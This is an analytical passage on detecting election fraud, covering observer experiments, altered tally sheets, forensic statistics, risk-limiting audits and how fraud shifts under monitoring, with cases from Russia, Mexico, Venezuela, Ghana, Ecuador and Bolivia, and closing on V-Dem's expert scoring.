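Tests that use only the official returns rely on assumptions about what honest voting looks like. Comparing the returns with a second record of the same votes doesn't require those assumptions. Suppose the election commission reports 340 votes for the ruling party at a station where an observer's signed copy of the count shows 140. A strong campaign or tactical voting might explain a total of 340, but not why two counts of the same ballots differ by 200.

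Checking official returns against a second record works only if whoever falsifies one cannot also falsify the other. The second record also covers only part of the process. A signed copy of the count can expose a change made later at the district office, but it will include any false ballots stuffed into the box before the count.

### Random observers in Moscow

Volunteers often observe stations near their homes or where they expect trouble, so results at observed and unobserved stations may differ even if the observers have no effect. If organizers choose the stations at random, both groups should have similar voters, and a large difference in results probably comes from the observers' presence.

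Enikolopov, Korovkin and colleagues (2012), in *Field experiment estimate of electoral fraud in Russian parliamentary elections*, used this idea in Moscow during the December 2011 State Duma election. As FREE Policy Briefs' *Accountability in Russia* explains, they listed the stations in each district by number and took every 25th, starting with the first. Citizen Observer, a Russian NGO, had enough volunteers to cover 156 of the 185 stations selected. The city had 3,164 ordinary stations in total. According to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013), the organizers kept the list secret from officials, and even from the observers, until the last possible moment.

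United Russia's share of the vote was 10.8 percentage points lower at the observed stations, and turnout was 6.5 points lower. This suggests the party's real share in Moscow was about 36% at most, compared with the official 46.5%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if the party's share typically varied by 15 points between stations, the average for 156 random stations would typically be off by only about 1.2 points. The researchers also checked that stations chosen in the same way had not differed from the rest in 2007.

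The 10.8-point difference is a minimum estimate if observers prevented only some of the fraud. If fraud added 20 points at unobserved stations and 10 at observed ones, the comparison would show a difference of only 10. Observers reported serious violations at 43 stations, and at another 38 they could not get a copy of the official count. At the remaining 75, United Russia's results clustered around 25%. Comparing only those 75 with the unobserved stations raises the estimated effect of fraud to 21 points, and the estimated number of false votes from 635,000 to 1,090,000.

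The higher estimate is less reliable because nobody assigned the violations at random. Some of those 75 stations may have had no violations because their officials were honest anyway, and their voters may also have differed from voters elsewhere. But an exit poll supports the estimate. In *2011 Russian legislative elections*, one of the researchers, Zakharov (2012), gives early figures for United Russia of 24.4% at stations without major violations and 27.5% in the pollster FOM's exit poll for Moscow.

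Even the lower estimate is uncertain for two reasons. The 29 selected stations that got no observers may have been unusual. Officials may also have moved fraud from observed stations to others, in which case the comparison would exaggerate total fraud.

By contrast, a second experiment at the same election found that observers had only small effects on turnout and the ruling party's vote. Buzin, Brondum and Robertson (2016), in *Election observer effects*, randomly assigned 768 observers to polling stations in 21 Russian cities. Such experiments measure how much fraud observers prevent. Observers may prevent little because there is little fraud or because officials cheat in front of them, so the result does not show that those cities had honest elections.

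This also makes it risky to use the Moscow result to validate national estimates. Behrens (2023), in *Statistical Detection of Systematic Election Irregularities*, trained a machine-learning program on simulated elections and estimated that 12% of votes in Russia in 2011 were altered. He treats the similar figure from Moscow as support. But the experiment covered only one city, and its results cannot be applied elsewhere, as Princeton University points out.

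Moscow's presidential vote of March 2012 provides better support for forensic methods. After protests over the December Duma election, tens of thousands of people observed the vote, and independent counts in the city nearly matched the official result. United Russia's share in December had been higher where turnout was higher, but FREE Policy Briefs reports that the link between turnout and Vladimir Putin's share disappeared in March. Moscow's neighbourhoods had hardly changed in three months, so permanent differences between them are unlikely to explain the December pattern.

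### Altered tally sheets in Mexico

Observers can also collect signed copies of the tally sheet, the form on which staff record a station's result. FREE Policy Briefs describe a preliminary comparison for St Petersburg in March 2012, based on copies from 269 stations. Putin had 50% in the copies and 65% in the official results, which suggests that officials above the station level changed the figures after the count.

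Observers can have trouble getting a copy of the tally sheet. In Zakharov's data from Moscow, each additional observer at a polling station cut the odds that an observer left without one by more than half.

No complete set of copies of the tally sheets exists for Mexico's 1988 presidential election. The authorities published results only by district, and the government destroyed the ballots in 1992. For *The Fingerprints of Fraud* (2019), Cantú therefore photographed the original tally sheets in the National Archive and looked for altered numbers. His data cover 53,249 polling stations.

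He had good reason to suspect the sheets. When early results looked bad for Carlos Salinas, the candidate of the ruling PRI, the president ordered officials to stop publishing them. Several days later, 300 district councils tabulated the official results. The PRI had a majority in every council, and the law allowed council officials to amend a station's result. In one district in Puebla, an opposition representative complained that the secretary was adding a zero to Salinas's totals, turning 73 votes into 730. Elsewhere, the PRI had 232 votes on a party's certified copy of a tally sheet and 1,422 on the district council's sheet.

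Cantú labelled 1,050 sheets by hand, half of them as altered, and used them to train a neural network, a program that learns visual patterns from examples. He included some sheets with innocent corrections among the unaltered examples so that the network would learn to ignore such corrections. To limit false positives, he classified a sheet as altered only if the network rated it at least twice as likely to be altered as unaltered. On labelled sheets not used in training, this method correctly identified 85% of the altered ones and 93% of the unaltered ones. It flagged only 5% of the sheets from Mexico's 2015 legislative election, whose count raised no such concerns.

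The program flagged at least 30% of the 1988 sheets, or about 16,000. Its errors do not change this total much. If 30% of the sheets were altered, it would catch 85% of those and wrongly flag 7% of the rest, so it would still flag about 30% of all sheets. About one in six of those flags would be wrong.

A more serious concern is that the program learned from Cantú's own judgments. He asked 200 online respondents and four students to classify samples of the sheets without seeing his labels. On a scale where 0 means agreement with him no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the respondents scored 0.28 and the students 0.48. Cantú calls this substantial agreement, which seems to overstate it. But he could also use witnesses' accounts of where officials had changed the results, so his labels may be better than those of the respondents and students.

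Innocent corrections are an unlikely explanation for most of the flagged sheets, because random errors should not favour one candidate or depend on who was watching. Salinas averaged 47% on the sheets classified as unaltered, while his median share on the altered ones was 65%. Alterations were also more common where the opposition had no representative at the station. The share of altered sheets ranged from less than 3% in Mexico City to 66% in the state of Tlaxcala.

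None of this shows who would have won an honest count. The program does not recover the original numbers, and it misses sheets that somebody replaced entirely. In one district in Chiapas, the sheets from 16 consecutive stations had the same typography and recorded every vote for Salinas.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Warner, Harris and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to look for edited numbers and other irregularities on forms from about 30,000 polling stations in Kenya's 2013 presidential election. They warn that researchers still know little about how such irregularities relate to systematic fraud. A correction may show only that an official made an arithmetic mistake. Corrections are stronger evidence of fraud if they consistently favour one side, as in Mexico, or if a copy of the form shows a different number.

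### Venezuela's published tally sheets

Venezuelan voting machines print a tally sheet when the polls close, and party witnesses can get a copy. The opposition prepared to collect these copies before the presidential election of 28 July 2024. The electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner but did not publish results by polling station. The opposition then published online copies of the sheets from more than 80% of the machines. On those sheets, the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, had about 67% of the vote and Maduro about 30%.

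The missing sheets could not have reversed this result. A 37-point lead on 80% of the vote equals about 30% of all votes, assuming the missing machines recorded about as many votes each as the others. Maduro would still have lost even if he had won every vote on the missing 20%.

The argument therefore depends on whether the published sheets are genuine. The government said they were forged but did not publish its own figures for each machine, which would have let anyone compare the two sets and check the disputed machines. The lack of these figures does not prove that the government committed forgery, but it left the opposition's sheets as the only detailed public record.

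The official totals were also suspicious. The first announcement gave Maduro 5,150,092 of 10,058,774 votes, González 4,445,978 and the other candidates 462,704. These are the closest whole numbers to 51.2%, 44.2% and 4.6% of the total. Genuine counts would almost never match three rounded percentages to within one vote, so someone probably calculated the counts from the percentages. An official who had received only rounded percentages could have done this to fill in the missing figures, but the tally sheets indicate a much larger problem than rounding.

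### Nine polling stations in Vlasikha

Researchers can rarely compare statistical evidence of fraud with physical evidence from the same polling stations. The September 2024 town council election in Vlasikha, near Moscow, is an exception. Podlazov and Makarov (2025), in *Dual approach to proving electoral fraud via statistics and forensics*, compare the two at all nine of its physical polling stations.

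Voting lasted three days. After each of the first two, staff put the day's ballots in a numbered security bag, sealed it and locked it in a safe. On the third day they opened the bags, stacked the ballots and read them aloud one by one. Observers recorded the process, so the researchers could reconstruct the order of the votes as well as the totals.

Photographs and videos showed that the sealing tape on many bags had changed overnight. At station 219, someone had replaced the whole bag with a duplicate that had the same serial number and forged signatures. The researchers believe the factory made pairs of bags with identical numbers, so a fraudster could open one bag, swap the ballots and reseal it with tape from the other. They found physical signs of tampering at seven of the nine stations.

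The statistical tests look for batches of identical ballots. Voters could choose up to five of 11 candidates, and honest ballots should arrive in a fairly random order. If half the voters support a candidate, the chance that 30 particular ballots in a row all name that candidate is about one in a billion. Even in a stack of 350 ballots, where such a run could start at 321 places, the chance of finding one is only about three in ten million.

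The second test counts how often the sequence switches between ballots that name the candidate and ballots that do not. In the same stack, chance would produce about 175 switches. A much lower count suggests that someone added a batch, even if partial mixing broke up the longest runs. The table gives the smaller of the two tests' probabilities, corrected for the number of candidates tested.

| Station | Physical signs of tampering | Probability of the sequence by chance |
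|---|---|---|
| 212 | Yes | 1 in 20,000 |
| 213 | Yes | 1 in 32,000 |
| 214 | Yes | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 215 | No | 1 in 160 |
| 216 | Yes | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 217 | Yes | 1 in 400 |
| 218 | Yes | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 219 | Yes | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 220 | Inconclusive | Less than 1 in a billion |

Podlazov and Makarov report agreement at eight of the nine stations, seven of them fraudulent and one honest. At station 220, only the statistics indicate fraud. The sequence recorded there contains three packs of identical ballots, 129 in total, the same number as in the first day's bag.

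However, the rate of agreement depends on the threshold. If a station counts as fraudulent only when the probability is below one in a billion, as the researchers prefer, the original tests agree with the physical evidence at five stations. With a threshold of one in a thousand, they agree at seven. Agreement at the eighth, station 217, requires another test, which checks whether each ballot names all five leading candidates. This test lowers the probability there to about six in a quadrillion.

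The extra test makes sense, because staff at station 217 had mixed the ballots thoroughly before counting them. But the researchers added it after their original tests failed to detect fraud there, so its success is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been. They also had only one honest station, far too few to estimate a false-positive rate. Even that station produced a fairly unusual sequence, and the researchers concede that their assumption of independent ballots may not be entirely correct.

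Their second paper is not a separate confirmation, because it uses the same nine stations. In *Statistical study of the transcript of vote counts in multi-member constituencies* (Podlazov and Makarov, 2025), they also measure how varied the ballots are, using a quantity called entropy:

I = −Σ fᵢ log₂ fᵢ,

where fᵢ is the share of ballots filled in a particular way. If every ballot is identical, I is zero. If voters split evenly between two fixed lists of candidates, it is 1. There are 1,023 valid ways to fill in a ballot, so completely random choices would give a value of about 10. The order of the ballots does not matter, which means that mixing cannot hide a batch from this measure. It was highest at station 215, the honest one, and below 1 at station 218. But low entropy can also mean that many people honestly voted for the same list, so the researchers use it only to compare stations.

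Makarov was a voting member of the town's election commission, which probably helped him get evidence but also makes him a participant in the dispute. He and Podlazov judged both the statistics and the photographs. Election commissions and the police dismissed the complaints, and courts declined four initial lawsuits on a technicality. According to the researchers, the police destroyed the bags they had seized at station 217 without examining them. An outside expert could still check the two researchers' judgment by examining the remaining photographs without knowing the statistical results.

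The evidence also leaves out the more than 40% of votes that people cast online. Online voting produced no bags to photograph and no sequence of ballots to analyse, so observers had very little evidence to check those results against.

### Mismatched turnout in Ecuador

When several elections take place on the same day, a polling station produces several counts of the same voters. In St Petersburg in 2011, comparing two such counts revealed implausible differences in support for United Russia. Behrens uses a simpler check in Ecuador, where each contest has its own ballot box and tally sheet. Blank and spoilt ballots count towards turnout, so all the sheets from a station should show the same number of voters. But at one station in Sidcay in 2019, the sheet for provincial prefect showed 54 voters and the sheet for mayor showed 208.

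Behrens calls mismatches like this undervoting irregularities. In the February 2017 general elections, presidential turnout differed from turnout for the regional parliaments at 2,980 of 39,319 stations. Poorly trained staff could have lost or miscounted some ballots. If they did so at random, the winner should do equally well, on average, at stations with large and small mismatches. But if someone added or removed ballots to help a candidate in only one contest, that candidate should do unusually well where the mismatch is large.

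Behrens simulates elections in which different proportions of the mismatched stations have this kind of fraud, then chooses the proportion that best fits the official returns. In artificial elections where the true values were 20, 40, 60 and 80%, the method estimated 25, 42, 54 and 82%. For the 2017 presidential election, it estimated 38%, with a 95% credible interval of 20–56%. For the less controversial 2019 local elections, the estimates ranged from 10 to 19%, and all the intervals included zero.

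The accuracy on artificial data is encouraging, but Behrens generated those data from the same model he used to analyse them. The results for 2019 are too imprecise to show that those elections were clean, since the upper limits of the intervals range from 39 to 52%.

The parliamentary results from 2017 are harder to accept. A separate regression found essentially no relationship between the size of the mismatch and the winner's share in the contests for the national and Andean parliaments, yet the simulation gives these two contests the highest estimates of fraud, at 52% and 54%. Behrens concludes that the simulation is more sensitive than the regression, but it may instead be responding to some other feature of the returns. The dissertation also gives two different estimates for the Andean contest, 18% in the text and 54% in the table.

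Behrens considers whether badly trained staff in rural areas, where the government was popular, might have caused the pattern. He finds no significant difference in mismatches between urban and rural stations, which counts against this explanation but does not rule out others.

A fraudster can avoid the test by adding the same number of ballots to every box. The second record is also less independent here than an observer's copy, because the same staff fill in all the sheets. A large mismatch is still a good reason to open the boxes at that station and recount the ballots, whether or not the national estimate is right.

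### Late votes in Bolivia

In Bolivia, a disputed statistical claim had serious consequences before anyone could check it properly. President Evo Morales needed a lead of at least ten points in the election of 20 October 2019 to avoid a runoff. The authorities stopped publishing the preliminary count when it was about 84% complete and his lead was just under eight points. When they resumed, his lead had passed ten. Observers from the Organization of American States (OAS) called the change drastic and hard to explain, and the OAS later presented a jump in Morales's share of late-counted votes as evidence of manipulation.

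A jump like this can look more suspicious than it is. For his lead to rise to the final official figure of about 10.6 points, Morales had to win the last 16% of the vote by about 25 points. That would be very odd if stations reported in random order, but not if his strongholds reported last.

Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez re-examined the returns and found they could explain the shift without fraud. Rural areas and certain regions, where Morales was popular, tended to report later, and this accounted for most of the trend. They attributed the apparent jump near the end to errors in the OAS's statistical method and in the coding of the data.

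The OAS replied that its conclusions did not depend on the statistics. Its auditors had also reported hidden computer servers, forged signatures and altered tally sheets, and it objected that critics of the statistical analysis had not dealt with this evidence. The reply is a fair defense of the overall verdict, because errors in the statistics do not invalidate the other evidence. But it does not support the claim about the late votes, and the forged sheets would need to involve enough votes to change whether the ten-point threshold was met.

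Morales resigned on 10 November, after weeks of protests, the publication of the OAS's preliminary audit and a call from the head of the armed forces for him to step down. The claim of a jump helped turn a disputed count into a political crisis, but Behrens oversimplifies by attributing the resignation to the alleged jump. Comparing the original tally sheets with the published figures at the late-reporting stations would have been slower than examining the shape of the curve, but much more informative.

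### Risk-limiting audits

A risk-limiting audit checks the announced winner against the paper ballots. Officials draw ballots at random and read them by hand. They stop once the sample provides strong enough evidence for the announced winner. If it never does, they count all the ballots by hand, and that count decides the result.

The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a winner who would have lost a full hand count. With a 5% limit, the audit catches a wrong winner at least 95% of the time. The chance that a confirmed winner is wrong also depends on how common wrong winners are, so it can differ from 5%.

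The simplest version is a ballot-polling audit. Suppose candidate A officially beat candidate B by 55% to 45%, and the risk limit is 5%. The auditors start with the number 1 and multiply it by 0.55/0.5, or 1.1, each time they draw a ballot for A, and by 0.45/0.5, or 0.9, each time they draw one for B. They confirm A's victory if the number reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

If the election was really a tie, each draw is equally likely to raise or lower the number by 10%, so on average it does not change. It behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where someone who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If A really lost, the chance is even smaller.

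If the official result is right, 600 random ballots should include about 330 for A and 270 for B. Starting at 1 and multiplying by 1.1 for each A ballot and by 0.9 for each B ballot gives about 20.2, just enough to stop. The audit therefore needs about 600 ballots on average, though the number varies with which ballots are drawn. The average is much the same for a large city as for a whole country, but it rises quickly as elections get closer. With a lead of two percentage points, it is about 15,000 ballots.

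A ballot-comparison audit checks fewer ballots than a ballot-polling audit because auditors compare each drawn ballot with the voting system's record of it. For an election with 64,000 ballots, an eight-point lead and a 10% risk limit, it needs about 80 ballots, compared with about 700 for ballot polling. But officials must be able to match each ballot to its record, and someone must check independently that the records add up to the announced total.

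Officials should also publish the results before they draw the sample, because a fraudster who knew which ballots they would check could falsify the rest. Several independent people should contribute to the random number that determines the draw, and the public should be able to watch. These conditions are hard to meet where the ruling party controls everyone involved.

The paper ballots must also be trustworthy. Voters need to mark them by hand or check what a machine printed, and officials need to protect them from when they are cast until the audit ends. In Vlasikha, the serial numbers on the bags matched the official log, but the ballots inside many of them were probably false. A risk-limiting audit on the third day would have compared the announced result with those ballots and might well have confirmed it. Once someone has swapped the ballots, no sampling can recover the original votes.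 Advocates of these audits therefore recommend a new election if enough ballots are compromised to change the winner.

Even with perfect custody of the ballots, an audit confirms only the count. If someone deceives, bribes or threatens a voter into marking a ballot for A, the auditors will correctly count it as a vote for A, so the audit won't detect the manipulation.

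## How governments change their methods when fraud is watched for

Observers and audits protect only the polling stations and stages of an election that they cover, which gives manipulators a reason to work elsewhere. Party workers can commit fraud in a nearby village that has no observers. Governments can rig the campaign instead of the count, or stop publishing the figures that analysts need.

### Displacement in Ghana

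Adding false names to the voter register makes ballot stuffing harder to notice. At the earlier station with 1,000 registered voters, 200 stuffed ballots raised turnout from 40% to 60%. If officials had also added 200 false names to the register, turnout would be only 50%.

Before Ghana's 2008 election, officials expected to register about 800,000 new voters but registered nearly two million. The provisional register listed more people than the country's estimated adult population. Some people had lost their voter cards and registered again by mistake, but the two main parties also accused each other of transporting supporters to register illegally.

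Ichino and Schündeln (2012), in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, tested whether observers reduced this inflation or just moved it. They grouped constituencies by their results in the previous election. In each group, they randomly chose one constituency to receive observers and two to receive none, which gave 13 constituencies with observers and 26 without. Within the 13, they sent observers unannounced to a random selection of about a quarter of the electoral areas, the small districts in which people register. They then compared how much the register had grown since 2004 in all 868 areas, where growth averaged about 26%.

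In constituencies with observers, the voter register grew by 3.5 percentage points less in observed areas than in unobserved ones. But an unobserved area's register grew by 2.7 points more for each observed area within 5 km, as would happen if party workers took their supporters to the next registration centre. The constituencies without observers are the baseline for judging the overall effect.

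| Electoral area | Growth compared with constituencies without observers |
|---|---|
| Observed, with no other observed area within 5 km | 7.6 points lower |
| Observed, with one other observed area within 5 km | 5.9 points lower |
| Unobserved, with one observed area within 5 km | 1.4 points lower |

Observers therefore displaced some irregular registrations but also reduced the total. Ichino and Schündeln estimate that observers lowered registrations in the 13 constituencies by 4,600. The same effect nationwide would mean about 87,000 fewer registrations in an election decided by fewer than 50,000 votes, but they warn that their constituencies were not a representative sample. The table also relies on an estimated 4.1-point reduction across whole constituencies. That estimate is less certain than the displacement, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about 9% of the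 time.

Observers could also have reduced honest registrations by slowing officials down, but this would not explain the extra growth nearby, because people may register only at the centre for their own area. When the researchers left nearby observers out of the calculation, they found no significant effect, so a simpler study might have concluded that the observers achieved nothing.

Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2016), in *Electoral Fraud or Violence*, looked for displacement of fraud on election day in 2012. They sampled 2,310 polling stations in 60 constituencies and randomly set the share of them with an observer at 30, 50 or 80% in each constituency. If party workers move fraud away from observers, unobserved stations should have more fraud in constituencies with a higher share of observed stations.

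Turnout was 4.5 points lower at observed stations, and voter intimidation was 7 points less common. Since the researchers randomly chose which stations to observe, the difference in turnout probably reflects multiple voting or false counts at unobserved stations. The comparison of intimidation is less reliable, because observers reported it at their own stations and party agents reported it at the rest. The estimates of displacement avoid this problem by comparing only unobserved stations with each other.

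Those estimates varied with local politics. In closely contested constituencies, intimidation at unobserved stations was 24.3 percentage points more common with the medium number of observers than with the lowest, and 9.8 points more common with the highest. In party strongholds, it was 11 to 12 points less common. Fraud may have moved within the strongholds, because suspiciously high turnout at unobserved stations there was 2.4 points more common with the highest number of observers. Asunka and colleagues call these results "statistically weak", however.

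They explain the difference by what each tactic requires. Fraud at a polling station usually needs officials who will cooperate or look away, and the dominant party can find such officials in many parts of its stronghold. Threatening voters needs much less cooperation, and the party has more reason to do it where the other side has many supporters. This is plausible, but if more observers push more intimidation elsewhere, the effect should have been largest with the most observers. Instead, it was less than half as large as with the medium number.

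Early accounts of the experiment made stronger claims about fraud than the later article did. A draft, *Election Observers and Electoral Fraud*, reported that fraud was 75% more likely at unobserved stations near observed ones than at stations with no observers nearby. *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, a brief from EGAP, a network of researchers who run such experiments, described the displacement in strongholds as very large. The later article's figures are averages over whole constituencies, so they are not directly comparable, but they don't support a claim that strong.

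### From election day to the months before

Emily Beaulieu and Susan Hyde studied 453 elections in 107 countries from 1990 to 2002 and found that opposition boycotts were 19% more likely when international monitors were present, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *In Search of Fair Elections*. They suspected that governments had turned to subtler cheating. Their term for this, quoted by the political science site Good Authority, is "strategic manipulation", in which governments invite observers for the international benefits, then cheat in ways that attract less criticism. An opposition party that expects observers to approve an unfair election may prefer to boycott it.

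This is indirect evidence, because a boycott does not show how a government cheated. Kelley (2011), in *Do International Election Monitors Increase or Decrease Opposition Boycotts?*, offers a simpler explanation. Observers tend to go to elections with serious problems, and those problems also cause boycotts. She matched observed elections with unobserved ones that were similar on measures such as earlier boycotts, cheating before the vote and violence. In the matched data, boycotts were less common when reputable organizations observed the election, while less credible organizations had no clear effect. If Beaulieu and Hyde were right, reputable observers should have provoked the most boycotts, because their approval is the most valuable to a government that cheats.

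Kelley also looked directly for a change in methods, using the US State Department's human rights reports. Of 419 monitored elections, nearly 27% had major cheating. She separates "blatant" cheating, which is hard to excuse, from administrative problems such as faulty voter lists, which a government can blame on inexperience. Elections with major administrative problems also had major blatant irregularities two-thirds of the time. When blatant cheating fell from one election to the next, administrative problems usually fell too, or stayed the same, whether or not observers were there.

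These findings are strong evidence against a general switch from blatant to excusable methods. They are weaker evidence about a change in timing, because Kelley's "blatant" category includes things that happen before the vote, such as biased media and the misuse of government resources. She also reports no shift towards the pre-election period, though in less detail, and acknowledges that her data would miss truly covert fraud.

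Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno argued more directly in 2012 that governments are making more use of manipulation before the vote, which observers are less likely to criticize or punish, according to a summary in the Wilson Quarterly, *Obsolete Observers?*. In one of their examples, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe condemned Armenia's 2003 elections after widespread reports of fraudulent voting and counting, and the president approached the next elections differently. Hyde had shown that observers reduced cheating at the polling stations they visited in those same 2003 elections, so the observers' success on election day may have contributed to the change.

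Simpser and Donno think the newer methods can damage government more than ballot stuffing does. Ballot stuffing affects one election, but a government that takes control of broadcasters or courts still controls them the following year. According to The Wilson Quarterly, both scholars still consider monitoring worthwhile, partly because it stops rulers from going back to stuffing.

Kelley's objection about where observers go is a problem for any comparison between countries, including theirs. *Improving Electoral Integrity* is one of several works to note that experiments tend to find benefits from monitoring, while cross-country studies tend to find no effect or harm. *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology* suggests that these findings may conflict because observer missions do not usually send observers to random polling stations. But both sets of findings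 could also be correct, because experiments measure what happens at polling stations, while cross-country studies can include what happens to newspapers and judges. If observers led a government to stuff fewer ballots and close more newspapers, an experiment would record the drop in ballot stuffing and a cross-country study would record the newspaper closures.

### Electronic votes and missing returns in Russia

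A government can also deprive analysts of data. In Russia's 2026 State Duma election, voters cast about 80% of Moscow's votes electronically, and Khairutdinov reports that the authorities published these results without a breakdown by polling station.

Every test in the earlier sections that uses returns needs many separate results. A city total provides only one last digit and one point on a plot of turnout against vote share, instead of the thousands that individual polling stations provide. Moscow's remaining paper votes are a poor substitute, because people who choose to vote on paper may support different parties from those who vote online.

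United Russia officially won 50.79% of the online vote. That is below its official 58% of the whole party-list vote but far above the 35% that IStories estimated for the genuine paper vote. Online voters may have favoured the party more than paper voters did, or someone may have added votes, but we can't tell which from the published figures.

The election was also the first federal election to use GAS Vybory 2.0, a new state system for managing votes. An IStories investigation concluded that the system allows officials to tamper with results and to upload unverified totals from online voting. This suggests an opportunity for fraud, but evidence that anyone used it would have to come from the system's internal records.

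Results from individual polling stations were also missing for the occupied parts of Ukraine other than Crimea. Boris Ovchinnikov calls these territories "black boxes" where officials could invent any figures.

Neither gap proves that officials meant to prevent statistical analysis. Online voting is convenient, and reporting from a war zone may be difficult. The commission also kept publishing returns for more than 80,000 polling stations, and analysts used them to calculate that millions of votes were doubtful. A government determined to hide its fraud would have had good reason to withhold those returns too, as Venezuela's did in 2024.

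### Votes moved between parties in Moscow

Ovchinnikov claims that officials also falsified the paper results at most Moscow polling stations, but used a different method than elsewhere. He says they changed how the votes were divided among candidates, on a scale not seen in the city since 2011. They do not seem to have inflated turnout. If he is right, the usual search for high turnout would miss much of the fraud in Moscow.

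IStories found the most specific evidence by comparing pairs of official protocols (signed result sheets). In the Mozhaisky district, the combined results for four polling stations changed on 21 September.

| Party | Protocol at 7:09 | Repeat protocol, by 17:30 |
|---|---|---|
| United Russia | 4,032 | 3,032 |
| Communist Party | 2,407 | 2,907 |
| A Just Russia | 482 | 982 |

A recount that corrects mistakes is very unlikely to take exactly 1,000 votes from one party and give exactly 500 to each of two others. The total number of ballots stayed the same, and the commission did not revise the results for individual candidates. In the Krylatskoye district, 2,500 votes changed party between the first and second protocols, including 1,445 of about 2,100 at one station.

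Oddly, the second Mozhaisky protocol gave the ruling party fewer votes than the first. Officials may have been partly undoing an earlier falsification, or helping A Just Russia reach the 5% threshold for seats. Another analyst, Stanislav Andreychuk, says that 60,000 votes for A Just Russia appeared on 21 September, exactly as many as it needed. An effort to get the party over the threshold could explain its extra 500 votes, but not the Communists' extra votes, since they had about 14% nationally and were already well above the threshold.

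At least one of the two Mozhaisky protocols must be wrong, whatever the motive. This weakens methods that assume all fraud benefits one party, as both Shpilkin's calculation and Mebane's eforensics model do. It does not establish Ovchinnikov's much broader claim about most stations in the city.

### Why so much fraud stays crude

Elsewhere in the same election, officials hardly seem to have tried to hide anything. Ivan Shukshin, an analyst cited by IStories, found that unusually many stations reported a turnout of exactly 30% on the first day, 40% on the second and 85% on the third. In part of Dagestan, neighbouring stations reported the same turnout to a hundredth of a percentage point. At two neighbouring stations in Kamchatka, turnout jumped from between 7 and 17% to exactly 100% two hours before the polls closed, and the same candidate received 97% at both. Officials reported these results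 even though statisticians had been publishing analyses of such figures for well over a decade.

Ghana's elections are far more competitive, but fraud there can be just as crude. Asunka and colleagues recorded turnout above 100% at about 4% of the polling stations in their sample.

One reason is that the people who falsify votes have their own interests. Party workers in Ghana often hope for a better position in the party, and because staff count the votes publicly at each station, party leaders can see how well each worker did. A worker gains by delivering a large number of votes, even if many workers doing the same produce an embarrassing national pattern. To make the pattern look natural, someone would have to coordinate thousands of people, any of whom might reveal the fraud.

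Getting caught often has few consequences, too. Under Ghanaian law, people who register falsely can be imprisoned for up to a year, but Ichino and Schündeln found that the authorities almost never prosecute them. In Russia, election commission head Ella Pamfilova said after the 2026 vote that the authorities had recorded only two cases of vote falsification nationwide.

Cheating also may not draw international criticism. Kelley reports that nearly 18% of monitored elections drew condemnation from at least one observer organization, although nearly 27% had major cheating. If the two figures cover similar sets of elections, at least a third of those with major cheating were not condemned.

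Some rulers may also want people to notice the fraud. Simpser's later book, *Why Governments and Parties Manipulate Elections* (2013), argued that blatant fraud can show strength and discourage opponents and officials from challenging a ruler. A believable win with 53% would not have that effect. Chechnya reported 94% turnout in 2026, compared with 36% in the Irkutsk region, which suggests that Chechnya's leaders were not worried about looking unusual. However, the returns cannot show whether a ruler ordered a landslide or eager subordinates produced it on their own.

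### Careless fraud and careful opponents

Researchers usually judge a forensic test by whether it detects fraud in elections where they know fraud took place. They often know because someone was careless, so the test's record does not measure how well it detects fraud by people who take care to hide it.

Suppose 80 of 100 manipulated elections involve careless fraud and 20 involve careful fraud. A test that catches 90% of the careless cases and 10% of the careful ones will catch 74 of the 100. But if only the careless cases are ever exposed by other means, researchers who check the test against known fraud will conclude that it catches 90%.

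If half of the careless manipulators then learn to be careful, the test catches 36 of the remaining 40 careless cases and six of the 60 careful ones, or 42 in all. Researchers who check the test against known fraud will still find a success rate of 90%. Detected cases will have fallen by more than 40%, so elections may look cleaner even though just as many are still manipulated.

Ichino and Schündeln warn of a similar error in data from election observers. If parties move fraud to places or stages that observers do not watch, cross-country measures may underestimate it, even in countries whose elections appear fairly clean.

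Laboratory experiments can avoid part of this problem by rewarding participants for avoiding detection, as Mack and Stoetzer did. But a government could employ people who know far more about the tests than those participants did.

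## How V-Dem turns expert answers into scores

When a government switches from stuffing ballot boxes to pressuring judges and editors, statisticians have less to find in the election returns, but people who follow the country's politics may still notice. V-Dem asks such people more than 200 questions about how politics works in 182 countries, and updates the results every year. It combines their answers into scores, the most basic of which is the electoral democracy index. This index runs from 0 to 1 and forms part of V-Dem's four other democracy indices.

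### Who the experts are

More than 5,000 experts have contributed to V-Dem so far, and 1,200 to 1,700 take part in each yearly update (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, *Methodology*, 2026). About three-quarters have doctorates and roughly 70% work at universities. The others include journalists, editors and judges.

V-Dem aims to have at least five experts answer each question for each country and year, including at least three who are citizens or permanent residents of the country. It usually recruits seven or more because some drop out. For small countries that few people study, it sometimes has fewer than five. It excludes people with close ties to political parties or senior officials.

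Experts answer only the surveys on subjects they know, such as elections or the courts, and they work alone. V-Dem keeps their names secret because taking part could be dangerous in a repressive country, and because governments have reasons to influence the ratings. It publishes the individual answers without names, so outsiders can see how far the experts disagreed.

V-Dem has also tested whether personal characteristics such as age, sex and education predict how experts rate a country. Only country of origin consistently did, with domestic experts giving harsher ratings. Whether the scores are biased in other ways is disputed.

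### One question and its five answers

After a national election, V-Dem asks its election experts whether the election was free and fair. It also asks seven narrower questions on subjects such as the voter register, vote buying and intimidation by the government. One concerns violence by people outside the government and the ruling party, and its answers show how much the wording leaves to judgment.

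| Answer | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Widespread violence for more than a week, with many deaths or refugees |
| 1 | Not really | Significant violence, but only for part of the period or in limited areas; a few people may have died |
| 2 | Somewhat | Limited violence for a day or two in a small part of the country; relatively few injured |
| 3 | Almost | A few isolated acts; nobody died and very few were injured |
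| 4 | Peaceful | No election violence between civilians |

The numbers rank the answers but don't measure the distance between them. The step from 0 to 1 may be a far bigger improvement than the step from 3 to 4. Experts may also disagree about where one answer ends and the next begins.

### Two experts who agree on the facts

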